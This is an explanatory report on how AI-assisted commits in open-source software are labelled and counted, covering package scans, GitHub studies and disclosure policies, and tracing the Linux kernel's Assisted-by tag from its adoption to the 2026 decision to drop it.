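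The comparison with similar tools is only partly fair. Claude Code's default label goes on commits that Claude Code makes, while the VS Code default put Copilot's name on commits that people made, sometimes because they had accepted a single suggestion. One user, dhimmel, observed that by this standard every automatic code formatter should also sign as a co-author. Another, sergeivaskov, joked that Copilot should then share the blame for bugs and answer the call when the system fails at two in the morning.

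Microsoft kept Copilot's co-author line for some commits. Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notes for version 1.145, released on 4 November. They include a setting, added by outside contributor Spencer Schoenberg, "to turn off Copilot's Co-authored-by trailer" in the Agent Host, the separate process in which VS Code now runs agent sessions. Copilot presumably adds the line in those sessions by default, since users would otherwise have little need for the setting. New sessions use Copilot unless the user picks another agent. When an agent makes the commit itself, AI involvement is clear. It is harder to detect when a developer has Copilot write five hundred lines in a chat, reads them and commits them by hand. Under the default that Microsoft restored in May, that commit carries no label.

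## How many commits carry a label

In 2026, several counts of labelled commits ranged from under 1 per cent to about 5 per cent of all commits, while a separate study found signs of coding agents in more than a fifth of GitHub projects. These figures differ mostly because the studies searched different projects and counted different things.

### A scan of heavily used packages

The most informative count of commits comes from an August 2026 scan of the code behind packages, which are pieces of software that programmers download from online registries and build into their own programs. The scan started with 8,605 packages from sixteen registries, chosen because a great deal of other software depends on them. Many packages share a repository and some are not on GitHub, which left 5,707 repositories, of which 5,682 could be copied. Of those, 3,533 had at least one commit, not counting merges,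 in the year ending 29 July 2026.

The scanner checked every commit from that year for four signals:

- a known AI agent as the author or committer
- a known AI tool in a Co-authored-by trailer
- an Assisted-by trailer that names an AI tool or model
- an attribution line in a particular tool's own format

The count excluded merge commits, so that projects that squash their pull requests and projects that keep every commit were counted on the same basis. It ignored tool names in the ordinary text of a message. It included an Assisted-by trailer only if the value named an AI, because developers also use that trailer to thank people. One raw match credited Daniel Stenberg, a human programmer. The count omitted any labels in git notes, which were not downloaded.

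Finding the right repository took some care. One nine-year-old utility package still lists a GitHub address that now belongs to a blockchain company. Following that link would have wrongly added 273 AI labels to the package's count.

Of 589,798 commits, 17,279 (2.93 per cent) carried a label. The monthly rate rose from 0.48 per cent in August 2025 to 5.32 per cent in July 2026, but most of the rise had happened by March, and the rate then stayed between about 4.6 and 5.3 per cent. Every commit counts once, regardless of size, and undeclared AI work counts as human.

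### Why RedMonk's figure was lower

RedMonk's *Who's Writing Open Source Code?* had earlier put the share at under 1 per cent. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, looked at about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026 in fifteen projects, five small, five medium and five large. It counted a commit only if the author was an autonomous agent or a co-author line named an AI tool.

The scanner from the package scan was also run on RedMonk's fifteen projects, with two signals and then with four, to find out what caused the gap. The table compares the results for January to June 2026, excluding merge commits.

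| Projects | Signals | Commits | Labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's fifteen | two | 17,323 | 94 | 0.54% |
| RedMonk's fifteen | four | 17,323 | 182 | 1.05% |
| Heavily used packages | two | 308,354 | 11,002 | 3.57% |
| Heavily used packages | four | 308,354 | 12,720 | 4.13% |

Adding two signals raises the rate by about half a percentage point in either set of projects, while switching from one set to the other raises it by about three points. The extra signals still matter for an individual project. In go-git, 269 of 731 commits had a label, and the two-signal rule would have found 12 of them.

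Neither set represents open-source software in general. RedMonk chose projects partly by how many contributors they have and how many others rely on them, and deliberately favoured the C language. The package list includes many smaller, newer repositories run by companies. Choosing different projects could produce a low or a high number, even if everything were counted correctly.

RedMonk acknowledged much of this. It called its figure "something of a floor" and thought AI use was almost certainly ahead of what the labels showed. But it also reassured readers that "AI slop", careless machine-made code, had not overrun these projects. The count can't support that, because it treats careless AI code as human when the contributor doesn't disclose it.

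### A few projects and one tool

Very few projects had a rate close to the 2.93 per cent average. Of the 3,533 active repositories in the package scan, only 687 had any labelled commit during the year, so the median rate was zero. The ten repositories with the most labels had 40.8 per cent of all labels, and the top hundred had 84.9 per cent.

A single company can also distort the figure for a whole programming community. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, had the highest rate, 6.84 per cent, of the nine registries with at least 30,000 commits. Repositories under Microsoft's accounts supplied 2,716 of NuGet's 2,842 labels, mostly through commits that an autonomous agent had authored. Across the scan, nearly all such commits came from Copilot, which is made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Without Microsoft's repositories, NuGet's rate drops to 0.88 per cent, below that of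 every other large registry. The scan included this check only for NuGet, so some of the other rates may also depend on one company.

Claude Code makes up 57 per cent of the tool names in the labels, Copilot 28 per cent, Cursor 4 per cent and Codex about 1 per cent. Claude Code also accounts for most of the growth in labelled commits. Over the year, the share of commits with an agent as author went from 0.40 to 0.41 per cent, while the share that declared AI help in a trailer or similar line rose from 0.08 to 4.92 per cent. Claude Code's co-author lines rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while Copilot's went from one to two. If developers had simply become more willing to declare AI help, the other tools' lines should have risen about as steeply.

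Anthropic released two new Claude models in February, so a jump in use is a more likely explanation. Because labels are on by default, more use produces more labels even if no one decides to disclose anything.

Claude Code also accounts for most of the labelled commits in counts of the whole of GitHub. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that it made 0.7 per cent of public commits in a week of late September 2025 and 4.5 per cent in a week of mid-March 2026. All AI tools together reached roughly 5 per cent, close to the package scan's figure for the same month. By December, Amplifying (2026), a firm that publishes a daily tracker of coding agents, credited Claude Code with 83 per cent of 225.8 million labelled commits and pull requests.

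Those percentages are a poor guide to which tools developers use. Amplifying counts Codex by pull requests and Replit Agent by the commits it saves after each prompt, and warns against reading the list as a ranking. Its *Coding Agents Index* also reports that some of its larger estimates can vary by 30 to 40 per cent from one run to the next.

### Counting projects instead of commits

A count of projects gives much larger numbers. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, looked for traces of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They estimated that between 22.20 and 28.66 per cent had adopted an agent by 21 February 2026.

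The lower figure, 22.20 per cent, combines two groups of projects. The study found 15,467 projects with files that configure or instruct an agent, or with an entry telling Git to ignore such files. Of the remaining 112,551 projects, 12,951 had labelled commits or recognisable pull requests, which brings the total to 28,418.

The higher figure allows for projects that used agents but left no trace. Of the projects with agent files, 61.03 per cent also had a visible trace in their commits. If the same holds for projects without agent files, the 12,951 with a visible trace would imply a real number of about 21,220. Adding the 15,467 projects with agent files gives 28.66 per cent. Nobody can check that assumption, because the additional projects have no visible trace, and Robbes and colleagues call the result a very rough approximation.

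Many projects can count as adopters even when few commits carry a label, because one file or one labelled commit is enough to qualify. In the package scan, 19 per cent of active repositories had at least one labelled commit during the year, but only 2.93 per cent of commits had a label. Among the projects that Robbes and colleagues could identify as adopters only from their commits, about half had labels on fewer than 5 per cent of the commits made since they began using agents.

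Many projects that adopt agents have no labelled commits. In *Agentic Much?*, 35 per cent of the projects with visible agent files had no trace of an agent in their commits. In the package scan, 125 of the 353 repositories with instruction files for agents, also 35 per cent, had no labelled commit in the year. Some of these projects may have written the file and never used the agent, while the rest used it and left no label.

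The project figures have kept rising. Robbes and colleagues estimated 15 to 19 per cent for October 2025, and a footnote to the journal version of their *Agentic Much?* gives 31.63 to 38.23 per cent by the end of May 2026. Adoption is much higher in new projects than in old ones. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) describes agents as already ubiquitous in new projects, with a significant amount of their activity still undetected.

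### The census of 180 million repositories

Khosravani and Mockus (2026) ran by far the largest search, described in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They used World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories, and reported that AI-labelled commits rose from 1.6 per cent of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026.

The percentages cover only the 315,426 projects that had at least one AI-labelled commit in the period, not all 180 million repositories. Leaving out projects with none raises the rate. The same restriction would remove four-fifths of the active repositories from the package scan, so the 6.7 per cent is not comparable with the scan's figures or RedMonk's.

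The totals are also uncertain, because even a search of 180 million repositories can miss most of the labels. Khosravani and Mockus found 886,122 Claude Code commits from December to April, whereas AI Focus reported 2.6 million in a single week of March. Part of the gap arises because the archive that Khosravani and Mockus searched is missing many recent commits, and their census merges copies of the same project. For Codex, they searched for "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli", but neither phrase appears in the co-author line that Codex began to add in February.

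By October 2025, the archive held 850,157 commits with some sign of Claude Code, but a search for Anthropic's address in the author field would find only 28,154 of them, or 3.3 per cent. This confirms, in a different archive, what Robbes and colleagues had found in their GitHub searches.

Codex has the opposite pattern, with 814,522 pull requests in a separate dataset of agents' pull requests but only 843 commits with a Codex signature in the archive. The same dataset has 5,137 pull requests from Claude Code, so counting only pull requests would suggest that hardly anyone used it. Khosravani and Mockus blame squash merges for losing Codex's attribution, but Codex wasn't labelling its commits at the time.

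### Do requests for disclosure work?

Many projects now ask contributors to declare AI use. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, read 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from the most popular projects on GitHub, and found that 48.8 per cent require disclosure. Among the disclosure locations that policies specify, 64.7 per cent are pull request descriptions and 26.7 per cent are commit messages. A count of labelled commits can therefore miss AI use that contributors disclosed as required.

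*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), an earlier study of AI disclosure policies, left open whether people comply by including the disclosures in pull requests and commits. The best comparison so far, *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (Li, Chase and colleagues, October 2026), covers eleven quantum computing software projects and eight mainstream scientific Python projects. All eight mainstream projects ask about AI use in their pull request template, the form that appears when someone opens a request, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do.

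From January to September 2026, the median mainstream project had a disclosure on 4.56 per cent of its pull requests, compared with 0.43 per cent for the median quantum project. For commits, the medians were 1.54 and 0.57 per cent respectively. The gap is widest in pull requests, where the templates request disclosure, so the result fits the idea that requesting it helps. Li and colleagues removed the templates' own wording before searching, because a form that mentions AI would otherwise count as a disclosure every time.

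But the two groups differ in much more than their templates. Quantum developers may use agents less, or use different ones. Every mainstream project has a disclosure request, so that group can't be used to compare projects with and without one. Rates also vary more within each group than between them, and one person can determine a project's rate. In one project, half of the 2026 commits carry a disclosure, and a single maintainer wrote 1,107 of its 1,145 commits with disclosures. Comparing the same projects before and after they added the request would give much better evidence.

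Even if the templates help, 4.56 per cent is low for projects that ask everybody. The same researchers surveyed people who work with quantum software, and 715 of the 917 who answered the question (78 per cent) reported using AI for quantum tasks. The share of pull requests that should have a disclosure may be different, because the tasks included reading papers and people who answer surveys may be unusually keen on AI. Still, it is hard to believe that the median quantum project received AI help on only one pull request in more than two hundred.

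A university course provides a clearer example of people following a disclosure rule. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (Parreira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) covers three years of a Cornell Tech master's course in which students build interactive devices. Students had to disclose AI use, and teaching assistants graded each project by reading its README (introductory page). The share of active repositories whose README named an AI tool rose from zero in 2022 to 66 per cent in 2025.

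Parreira and colleagues found no co-author trailers from AI agents in the 23,065 commits from all three years. The students disclosed their AI use in places where somebody would look. Some probably had no trailer because code pasted from a chatbot doesn't come with one.

The 66 per cent figure probably overstates how many students disclosed AI help with their own work, because the search also matched names like Llama and Whisper, which are AI models that a student might build into a talking device without using AI to write the code. Only 42 per cent of the 2025 repositories had a sentence crediting an AI tool with a particular piece of work. The data also come from a single course in which students were graded, whereas maintainers don't grade contributors.

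### What a count of labels measures

The number of labelled commits depends mostly on how the popular tools are configured and how developers respond to that, but also on each project's rules. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined the instruction files for agents in 22,854 popular repositories. Among files with rules on commit messages, 7.4 per cent prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5 per cent require it. Among those with rules on pull request descriptions, 5.7 per cent require disclosure and 1.9 per cent prohibit it. An AI model classified the rules, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but two projects that use agents equally can have very different counts because their rules differ.

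This makes changes over time hard to interpret. The flat rate in the package scan after March could mean that agent use in those projects had levelled off, or that use kept growing while more people turned their labels off.

The count of labelled commits is a lower bound on the number of commits in which AI had some part. False labels could push it too high, but they probably had little effect in the package scan. Only about 250 of the Copilot labels came from anything other than its agent, so the stray co-author lines from VS Code can have added very little. The count doesn't measure how much of the code AI wrote. Robbes and colleagues found that commits with agent help are larger than those by humans alone, so the agents' share of changed lines may well be higher than their share of commits.

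A rate of 5 per cent is therefore good evidence that agents contribute more than a negligible amount to widely used software, but it is not evidence that humans wrote the other 95 per cent.

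## The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag

Most of the labels counted so far are ones that coding tools add by default. The Linux kernel project instead wrote its own rule for labelling AI help, published it in early 2026, simplified it that summer and decided in October to drop it. Kernel developers argue mostly on public mailing lists, so anyone can read their reasons for each decision.

The label is a trailer, which kernel developers call a tag. They send their changes, or patches, by email instead of opening pull requests. Each email holds the commit message, a line of three dashes, and the change itself. When a maintainer accepts the patch, the text above the dashes becomes the commit message and Git discards any comments below them. A series of related patches usually comes with a cover letter, an introductory email that does not become a commit. AI use disclosed above the dashes is therefore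 recorded in the project's permanent history, while a disclosure below the dashes or in the cover letter reaches only people who read the emails.

### An undisclosed patch

The dispute began with a conference talk Sasha Levin gave in June 2025. Levin had used a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI inside coding agents, to generate a kernel patch. Corbet reports that this surprised some developers, including the maintainer who had accepted the patch. The kernel had no rule on the subject, and Levin understood the policy at the time to hold agents' contributions to the same requirements as anyone else's.

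In *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), David Alan Gilbert then suggested disclosing LLM use with a Generated-by tag for any tool that creates a patch. This would have grouped LLMs with software such as Coccinelle, a program for making systematic changes to C code that kernel developers had long accepted. Levin suggested Co-developed-by, an existing tag for joint authors, which would have credited an LLM like a human co-author. David Hildenbrand, a maintainer, thought a new tag such as Assisted-by would fit better.

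Konstantin Ryabitsev had also suggested that name, but preferred to keep the disclosure out of the commit. His sample text for a cover letter describes a series partly generated with an imaginary model, jokingly named "InsensitiveClod o4 Hokus", and then heavily modified to remove the model's mistakes. None of the proposed tags had room to describe what the human did afterwards.

In another message from that summer's discussion, the sender favoured putting the tag in the commit message, partly because a permanent tag might help other projects that use the kernel's licence but refuse AI-generated code.

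### Why an AI cannot sign off

Every kernel patch already needed a Signed-off-by tag, which the submitter adds to certify a legal statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits AI agents from adding this tag, because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

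The ban on AI sign-offs made Co-developed-by an awkward choice, because kernel practice normally requires a sign-off alongside that tag. Crediting an LLM there would have required either a certification it cannot give or an exception to the rule. Assisted-by has no such requirement. It records help from a tool, and the person responsible for the result is named in Signed-off-by.

When Michal Hocko asked how maintainers could know whether AI-written code contained somebody else's copyrighted work, Levin again relied on the sign-off. He argued that by signing, the submitter vouches that it doesn't. The sign-off establishes who is responsible for a copyright problem but doesn't help anybody notice one. Corbet noted that submitters are probably no better placed than maintainers to tell whether code has been copied. An LLM can reproduce existing code that its user has never seen. Copilot flags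 some matches with public code in its session logs, but a contributor who uses another tool may get no warning.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, did not think copyright justified special treatment for AI. In a mailing-list reply, he argued that the same questions arise with all code, and that the kernel already contained several million lines of generated definitions for AMD graphics chips (Torvalds, 2025). The comparison is weaker than it looks, because those definitions presumably come from AMD's own hardware descriptions, whereas nobody can say with confidence which code an LLM drew on for a given function.

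### The rule in Linux 7.0

Maintainers discussed the question at their annual summit in Tokyo in December 2025, and Levin then wrote up what they had agreed. Levin's *[PATCH] README* first put the text in the kernel's README, the file that introduces the project. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation and writes for LWN, worried that guidance for AI tools would come to dominate a file intended for humans. Levin moved the text to a separate document and left a notice in the README that any LLM "MUST read and follow" it. Corbet said he would apply the change if nobody objected, and a few weeks later reported that nobody had.

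Torvalds merged the document on 10 February 2026, according to its *History log*, and it shipped with Linux 7.0. The required format, with the example from the document, was:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

Contributors could list specialised code-analysis tools at the end of the tag, but not ordinary tools such as editors and compilers. According to the document, the tag helps "track the evolving role of AI in the development process". In 2025, developers had argued for other purposes, namely guiding reviewers and finding faulty or legally doubtful code later.

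The project did little at first to make people comply. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* traces the document to a promise to put something in writing, with no commitment to enforce it. In *[PATCH] docs*, Corbet proposed adding a warning to the general guide for contributors that leaving out the tag "may impede the acceptance of your work". The script that checks patches for mistakes did not recognise the tag, and it reported an error even when contributors used the tag correctly, because it expected an email address after the colon instead of a model name, as Levin (2026), in *[PATCH v2] checkpatch*, explained when submitting a fix in March.

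### The July 2026 dispute

Christian Brauner, a maintainer, reopened the argument on 1 July. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* complained that the kernel's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform" for AI companies, and did not see what anyone gained from knowing which model a contributor had used. Brauner suggested that the idea was perhaps to publish statistics on LWN.

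Corbet (2026) replied ten minutes later that this wasn't in the plans. Corbet recalled earlier discussions about using the tag to find commits by an LLM on the losing side of a copyright ruling, or by one prone to introducing a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet declined to guess whether either use would ever prove useful.

Brauner wanted to drop the disclosure requirement entirely, but offered "Assisted-by: LLM" as a compromise. That tag would still alert reviewers who wanted to be careful with AI-written patches, but it would serve neither of Corbet's uses, because searching for one model's commits requires the model's name.

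The next day Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement. Layton argued, as quoted in a reply by Stoakes (2026), that not everyone followed the rule, that the tag advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had made clear why the kernel project wanted the information. Layton later expressed no strong preference either way, but wanted anyone who favoured keeping the tag to explain how they would use it.

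Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, valued the tag because it helped him decide how to review a patch. He did not care about statistics or the tag's exact wording. If he suspected that somebody had left it out, he could ask them, and they would be to blame if they lied. He also saw no harm in allowing model names, though he later mentioned companies that refuse to let the name appear. Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Chehab (2026), raised a related concern that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not yet public.

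Vlastimil Babka thought the approach could not work because a contributor confronted about a missing tag can deny using an LLM, and the maintainer has no definite proof. Babka believed this had already happened in the kernel's memory-management code, and concluded that such a rule penalises people who disclose, so they stop disclosing (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). Babka would rather have dropped the tag and made it easier for maintainers to give low priority to anything they judged to be AI slop.

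Krzysztof Kozlowski agreed, and described the penalty from the reviewer's side. Kozlowski said that slop would always arrive without the tag, whereas seeing it on a reasonable patch set off "spider-senses" and caused "unnecessary prejudice". Kozlowski trusted or distrusted the person, whatever tools they used. This was one reviewer's report of the effect on their own judgement, but experiments can test whether disclosure lowers people's opinion of a piece of work.

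Assisted-by tags can be accurate and still be a poor guide to which patches need attention. Suppose a maintainer receives 40 patches written with an LLM, 30 from people who understand their code and 10 from people who don't. The tag appears on 12 of the 30 and on none of the 10. A maintainer who looks harder at tagged patches will spend all of that extra effort on good work.

Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) defended the tag on different grounds, replying to Kozlowski that incomplete data is worth more than none. Without a disclosure rule, asking contributors whether they used AI is an accusation, and Stoakes had already had a "very unpleasant experience" after making one in what seemed a blatant case. A tag lets reviewers raise the subject more easily, and requiring it makes it harder for contributors to justify not disclosing their use of AI.

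The example weakens Stoakes's argument less than Kroah-Hartman's, because part of the benefit comes from having a rule, even if many people ignore it. But the maintainer still has to be willing to ask, and Babka was right that a denial ends the conversation. Requiring contributors to describe their use of AI somewhere in the email would give a reviewer the same chance to ask without putting a tag in the permanent history.

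Kozlowski also doubted that the tags would help with copyright. He questioned whether developers would go through the history and revert every commit that an LLM had helped with if a court ruled against it. They might well decide not to, but a list of the affected commits would still help them work out how large the problem was, even if they rewrote only a few. The more serious difficulty is that the list would leave out any LLM use that contributors had not declared.

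As an alternative, Brauner suggested letting each subsystem, such as memory management or networking, set its own rule instead of having a kernel-wide one. Hildenbrand was unsure about tags that differed between subsystems and wanted either one very simple rule for the whole kernel or none.

### Maintainers who removed the tag

By 22 July, the participants had mostly settled on Brauner's shorter form. In a message quoted by Layton (2026), Brauner had suggested merging it and discussing separately whether to record how the LLM was used. Corbet prepared the change but was nervous about applying it, because he did not think the documentation maintainer should set this kind of policy. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, asked the kernel's Technical Advisory Board whether it agreed with the change, since the document had originally come from the board.

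Corbet also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, "a practice that would seem to undermine the whole policy". The message does not name the maintainer or give a reason. Corbet asked whether the shorter form would be enough to end the practice, which suggests that the complaint about advertising was part of the reason.

A maintainer can easily remove the tag by editing the commit message while applying the patch. Anyone who later counts tags in the permanent history will then treat the commit as undeclared, even though the contributor complied by disclosing AI use. The original email remains in the public archives, so comparing archived patches with the resulting commits would show how often maintainers remove the tag.

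The version of *AI Coding Assistants* in use in September has the new format, "Assisted-by: LLM", with analysis tools still optional. It also has a procedure for AI assistants that find and fix bugs. The assistant must test its fix and commit it with an Assisted-by tag but no sign-off. It must never send anything itself, so a person has to read the result and submit it.

### How much should the label record?

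"Assisted-by: LLM" covers a wide range of work. One message in the July thread lists seven kinds of assistance, from generating a whole patch with a single prompt to learning something from the AI summary above Google results. Its writer used the tag when an LLM had written the patch, whether or not a human had checked every line. The writer did not use it for exploring designs, finding the cause of a bug or reviewing finished code, because then almost every patch would qualify.

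Kernel developers have begun to run LLMs on other people's patches. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and an August message in which Jakub Kicinski described running several leading models on each patch. In July, Jori Koolstra had asked whether a patch reviewed by Sashiko would need a tag too. If it did, nearly every patch would soon have the tag, and it would no longer distinguish one patch from another.

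The opposite problem is that the tag looks the same whether the contributor checked every line the LLM wrote or none of them, which is probably what a reviewer most wants to know. In the July thread, Hildenbrand (2026) proposed adding a comment on how much the LLM was used, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Nobody would write the last of these, because a contributor who has not understood the patch either doesn't realise it or has a good reason to hide it.

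Ryabitsev tried a more compact version while working on b4, a tool for kernel developers. One of its commits has the line "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", where "codegen" means writing code. Ryabitsev found it fairly easy to teach an agent to add these notes through its instruction file. But the agent has access only to its own session, so it cannot record that the developer rewrote half the code the next morning or took the design from another chatbot.

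Projects outside the kernel have made different choices. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Andre Hora and Romain Robbes examined 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found 118 with a policy on AI contributions. Of those policies, 78 per cent allow such contributions, 22 per cent discourage them, and 51 per cent require disclosure.

One of the more precise disclosure rules belongs to picoclaw, which has three levels:

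- "Fully AI-generated" means that AI wrote the code and the contributor reviewed and validated it.
- "Mostly AI-generated" means that AI produced a draft and the contributor changed it significantly.
- "Mostly Human-written" means that the contributor led, with suggestions from AI or no AI at all.

Every picoclaw pull request must state its level of AI involvement, even if no AI was used. A missing statement therefore means that the contributor skipped the question, whereas a missing Assisted-by tag may mean that no AI was involved, that the contributor didn't know the rule or that a maintainer removed the tag. The scale's weakness is that its last level covers both people who used no AI and people who accepted many suggestions. It also has no level for unreviewed AI code, which picoclaw does not accept.

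The table compares these schemes for one patch, in which a developer wrote the fix by hand and an LLM wrote the tests.

| Scheme | What the contributor would write | What the reviewer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel, February 2026 | Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus | What the LLM did |
| Kernel, by September 2026 | Assisted-by: LLM | What the LLM did, and which one it was |
| Comment after the tag | Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases | Which LLM it was |
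| Purposes in brackets | Assisted-by: LLM [tests] | Which LLM it was |
| picoclaw's levels | Mostly Human-written | Whether AI helped at all |

The more specific schemes are better for reviewers, who can check the tests more closely and treat the fix as ordinary work. But contributors then have to keep track of what they used an LLM for. Records that identify individual lines of AI code don't rely on the contributor's memory, but they have technical problems.

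Many other policies are looser about when disclosure is necessary. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, asks for it when a "significant portion" of the code is AI-generated. Hugo, another website builder, uses "substantial", and Oh My Zsh, a set of add-ons for the command line, uses "meaningfully". Two honest contributors could read these words differently and disagree about whether to disclose. Ghostty, a terminal program, avoids this ambiguity by requiring contributors to disclose all AI use, name the tool and state how much it helped. In 2025, Steve Rostedt suggested a narrower test for the kernel, requiring disclosure whenever AI creates an algorithm. That would exclude tidying and translation, though developers could still disagree about what counts as an algorithm.

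The project behind Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, asks agents as well as their users to mark the title of the pull request, and offers "expedited processing" in return. An agent that reads the guidelines and wants its request handled quickly has a reason to label itself, whereas the kernel's rule gave contributors no such reason. Hora and Robbes don't report whether agents comply.

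Hora and Robbes found that 74 per cent of the policies require a human in the loop, so projects ask for a responsible person more often than for a label. At least four policies explicitly do not require disclosure. The policy of the ClickHouse database compares AI to a keyboard. The kernel was about to move in the same direction.

### What reviewers did with the tag

The best evidence that anyone used the tag comes from maintainers' credible first-hand accounts. Kroah-Hartman wrote that it was already useful for many patches in his subsystems. Stoakes found it useful for bringing up LLMs during review. Laurent Pinchart, in the same thread, used knowledge of AI involvement to decide how to review a patch and what priority to give it, but he needed only a readable statement when the patch arrived, not a tag.

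Kroah-Hartman and Stoakes gave no figures for whether they found more faults in tagged patches, or whether closer review of those patches caught bugs that an ordinary review would have missed. Kernel fixes usually name the commit that introduced the bug, so a rough test would be to compare how often tagged and untagged commits later needed a fix. The result would be hard to interpret, since many untagged commits also had help from an LLM.

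The tag's value for tracing copyright problems and security flaws remained hypothetical. Corbet described both as possibilities in July, and the format dropped model names soon afterwards. Few people were interested in even counting the tags, which takes one search of the history. In September, Torvalds joked that AI might be to blame for the unusual size of a test release of Linux 7.3. Constantin (2026) observed in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the kernel already had a tag that could answer the question and that nobody had checked. A count would have set a lower limit on AI's share of the release, but it could not have ruled out AI as the cause, because so many contributors left the tag out.

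### The decision to drop the rule

At the 2026 Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October, about thirty developers agreed that the tag no longer served its purpose. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that low compliance was the main reason. About 10 per cent of commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate (a late test version), carried the tag (1,884 of 18,533). Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90 per cent of contributors now used LLMs.

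The two percentages are closer than they appear, because Airlie's guess was about people, many of whom may use an LLM for only some of their patches, while the other figure is a share of commits. But even if only half of the 18,533 commits had any AI help, about four in five of the AI-assisted ones would have lacked the tag.

The summit stopped asking for the tag while its use was still growing. Corbet had counted 706 tagged commits in the first release candidate of Linux 7.2, about 5 per cent of the total and roughly double the rate a few months earlier. More people may have been following the rule, or the same share of people may have been using LLMs more.

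Some contributors had never read the rule. Others did not disclose their use of LLMs, partly because they feared a backlash, and few maintainers asked about it. Corbet said, as he had on the list in July, that the choice was to enforce the rule or drop it. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using the tools, and worried that a compulsory tag might discourage them from using AI at all. Brauner again called the tag pointless, while Shuah Khan still found it useful. Kroah-Hartman, its strongest defender in July, now supported removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

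Thomas Gleixner half-joked about replacing Assisted-by with a Not-assisted-by tag. Arnd Bergmann thought this would be a handy way to decide whom to spend time helping. Koolstra had made a similar point in July, explaining that the kernel's mentors want to help people who may stay in the community. A Not-assisted-by tag would reverse the incentive, because contributors would benefit from adding it. Careless contributors would gain the most by adding it falsely, and maintainers would have no better way than before to prove that a contributor had used AI.

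Levin posted a patch the next day to remove the requirement from the documentation and the tag's special handling from the checking script. Pinchart objected that the kernel still needed clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Torvalds replied that by this logic developers should also give up compilers and write everything in assembly language. In his view, contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. That is a good argument against banning AI, but a disclosure rule doesn't ban it, and Pinchart still needed information when a patch arrived.

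Torvalds made a more useful disclosure that same week. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) quotes a report on ten patches he made with Claude Code. Torvalds explained that the assistant had written the implementation, the tests and the first draft of the documentation under his direction, and that he had run the speed tests himself. This gave reviewers much more information than "Assisted-by: LLM" would have. They later found a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on the timing of simultaneous operations.

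Linuxiac noted on 16 October that nobody had merged Levin's patch, although Slashdot's headline described the change as already in force. Posch thought the patch seemed certain to be accepted. Ten days later, *Linux перестанет спрашивать, писал ли код ИИ* ("Linux will stop asking whether AI wrote the code"; Antipov, 2026) still described the change as yet to happen.

After the decision, a human must still sign off every patch and answer for its contents, and a separate document on generated content stays unchanged. Maintainers still want to know how contributors made their patches, and attendees at the summit suggested explaining this in the cover letter, as Ryabitsev had in July 2025. Reviewers will see the explanation when they need it, but it won't be in the kernel's Git history, so anyone who later wants to find AI-assisted commits will have to search the email archives.

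## Line-by-line records of AI authorship, and what merging does to labels

The Linux kernel's tag covered a whole patch, and a co-author line covers a whole commit, so Tom can't tell from either which lines an agent wrote. Two newer designs, Git AI and Agent Trace, record authorship line by line. Git AI is an extension to Git that keeps its records in git notes. Agent Trace is a file format that the company behind the Cursor code editor proposed in 2026. When these records are right, they are more useful than a trailer, but merging destroys them more easily.

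### One hundred lines, three authors

Suppose Priya's invoice fix grows into a pull request that adds 100 lines in five commits:

1. Claude Code drafts the new tax calculation, 70 lines, and labels its commit.
2. Priya changes 10 of those lines and writes 12 of her own, with no label.
3. Codex writes 12 lines of tests and labels its commit.
4. Codex adds 2 lines to repair a failing test and labels that commit too.
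5. Priya writes 4 lines of comments, with no label.

The finished code has 74 lines that an agent wrote and nobody changed, 10 that an agent wrote and Priya edited, and 16 that Priya wrote herself. The AI share is 74% or 84%, depending on whether the edited lines count as AI-written.

| Unit | AI share |
|---|---|
| Lines, if the edited ones count as Priya's | 74% |
| Lines, if the edited ones count as the agent's | 84% |
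| Commits with a label | 60% |
| Pull requests with a label | 100% |

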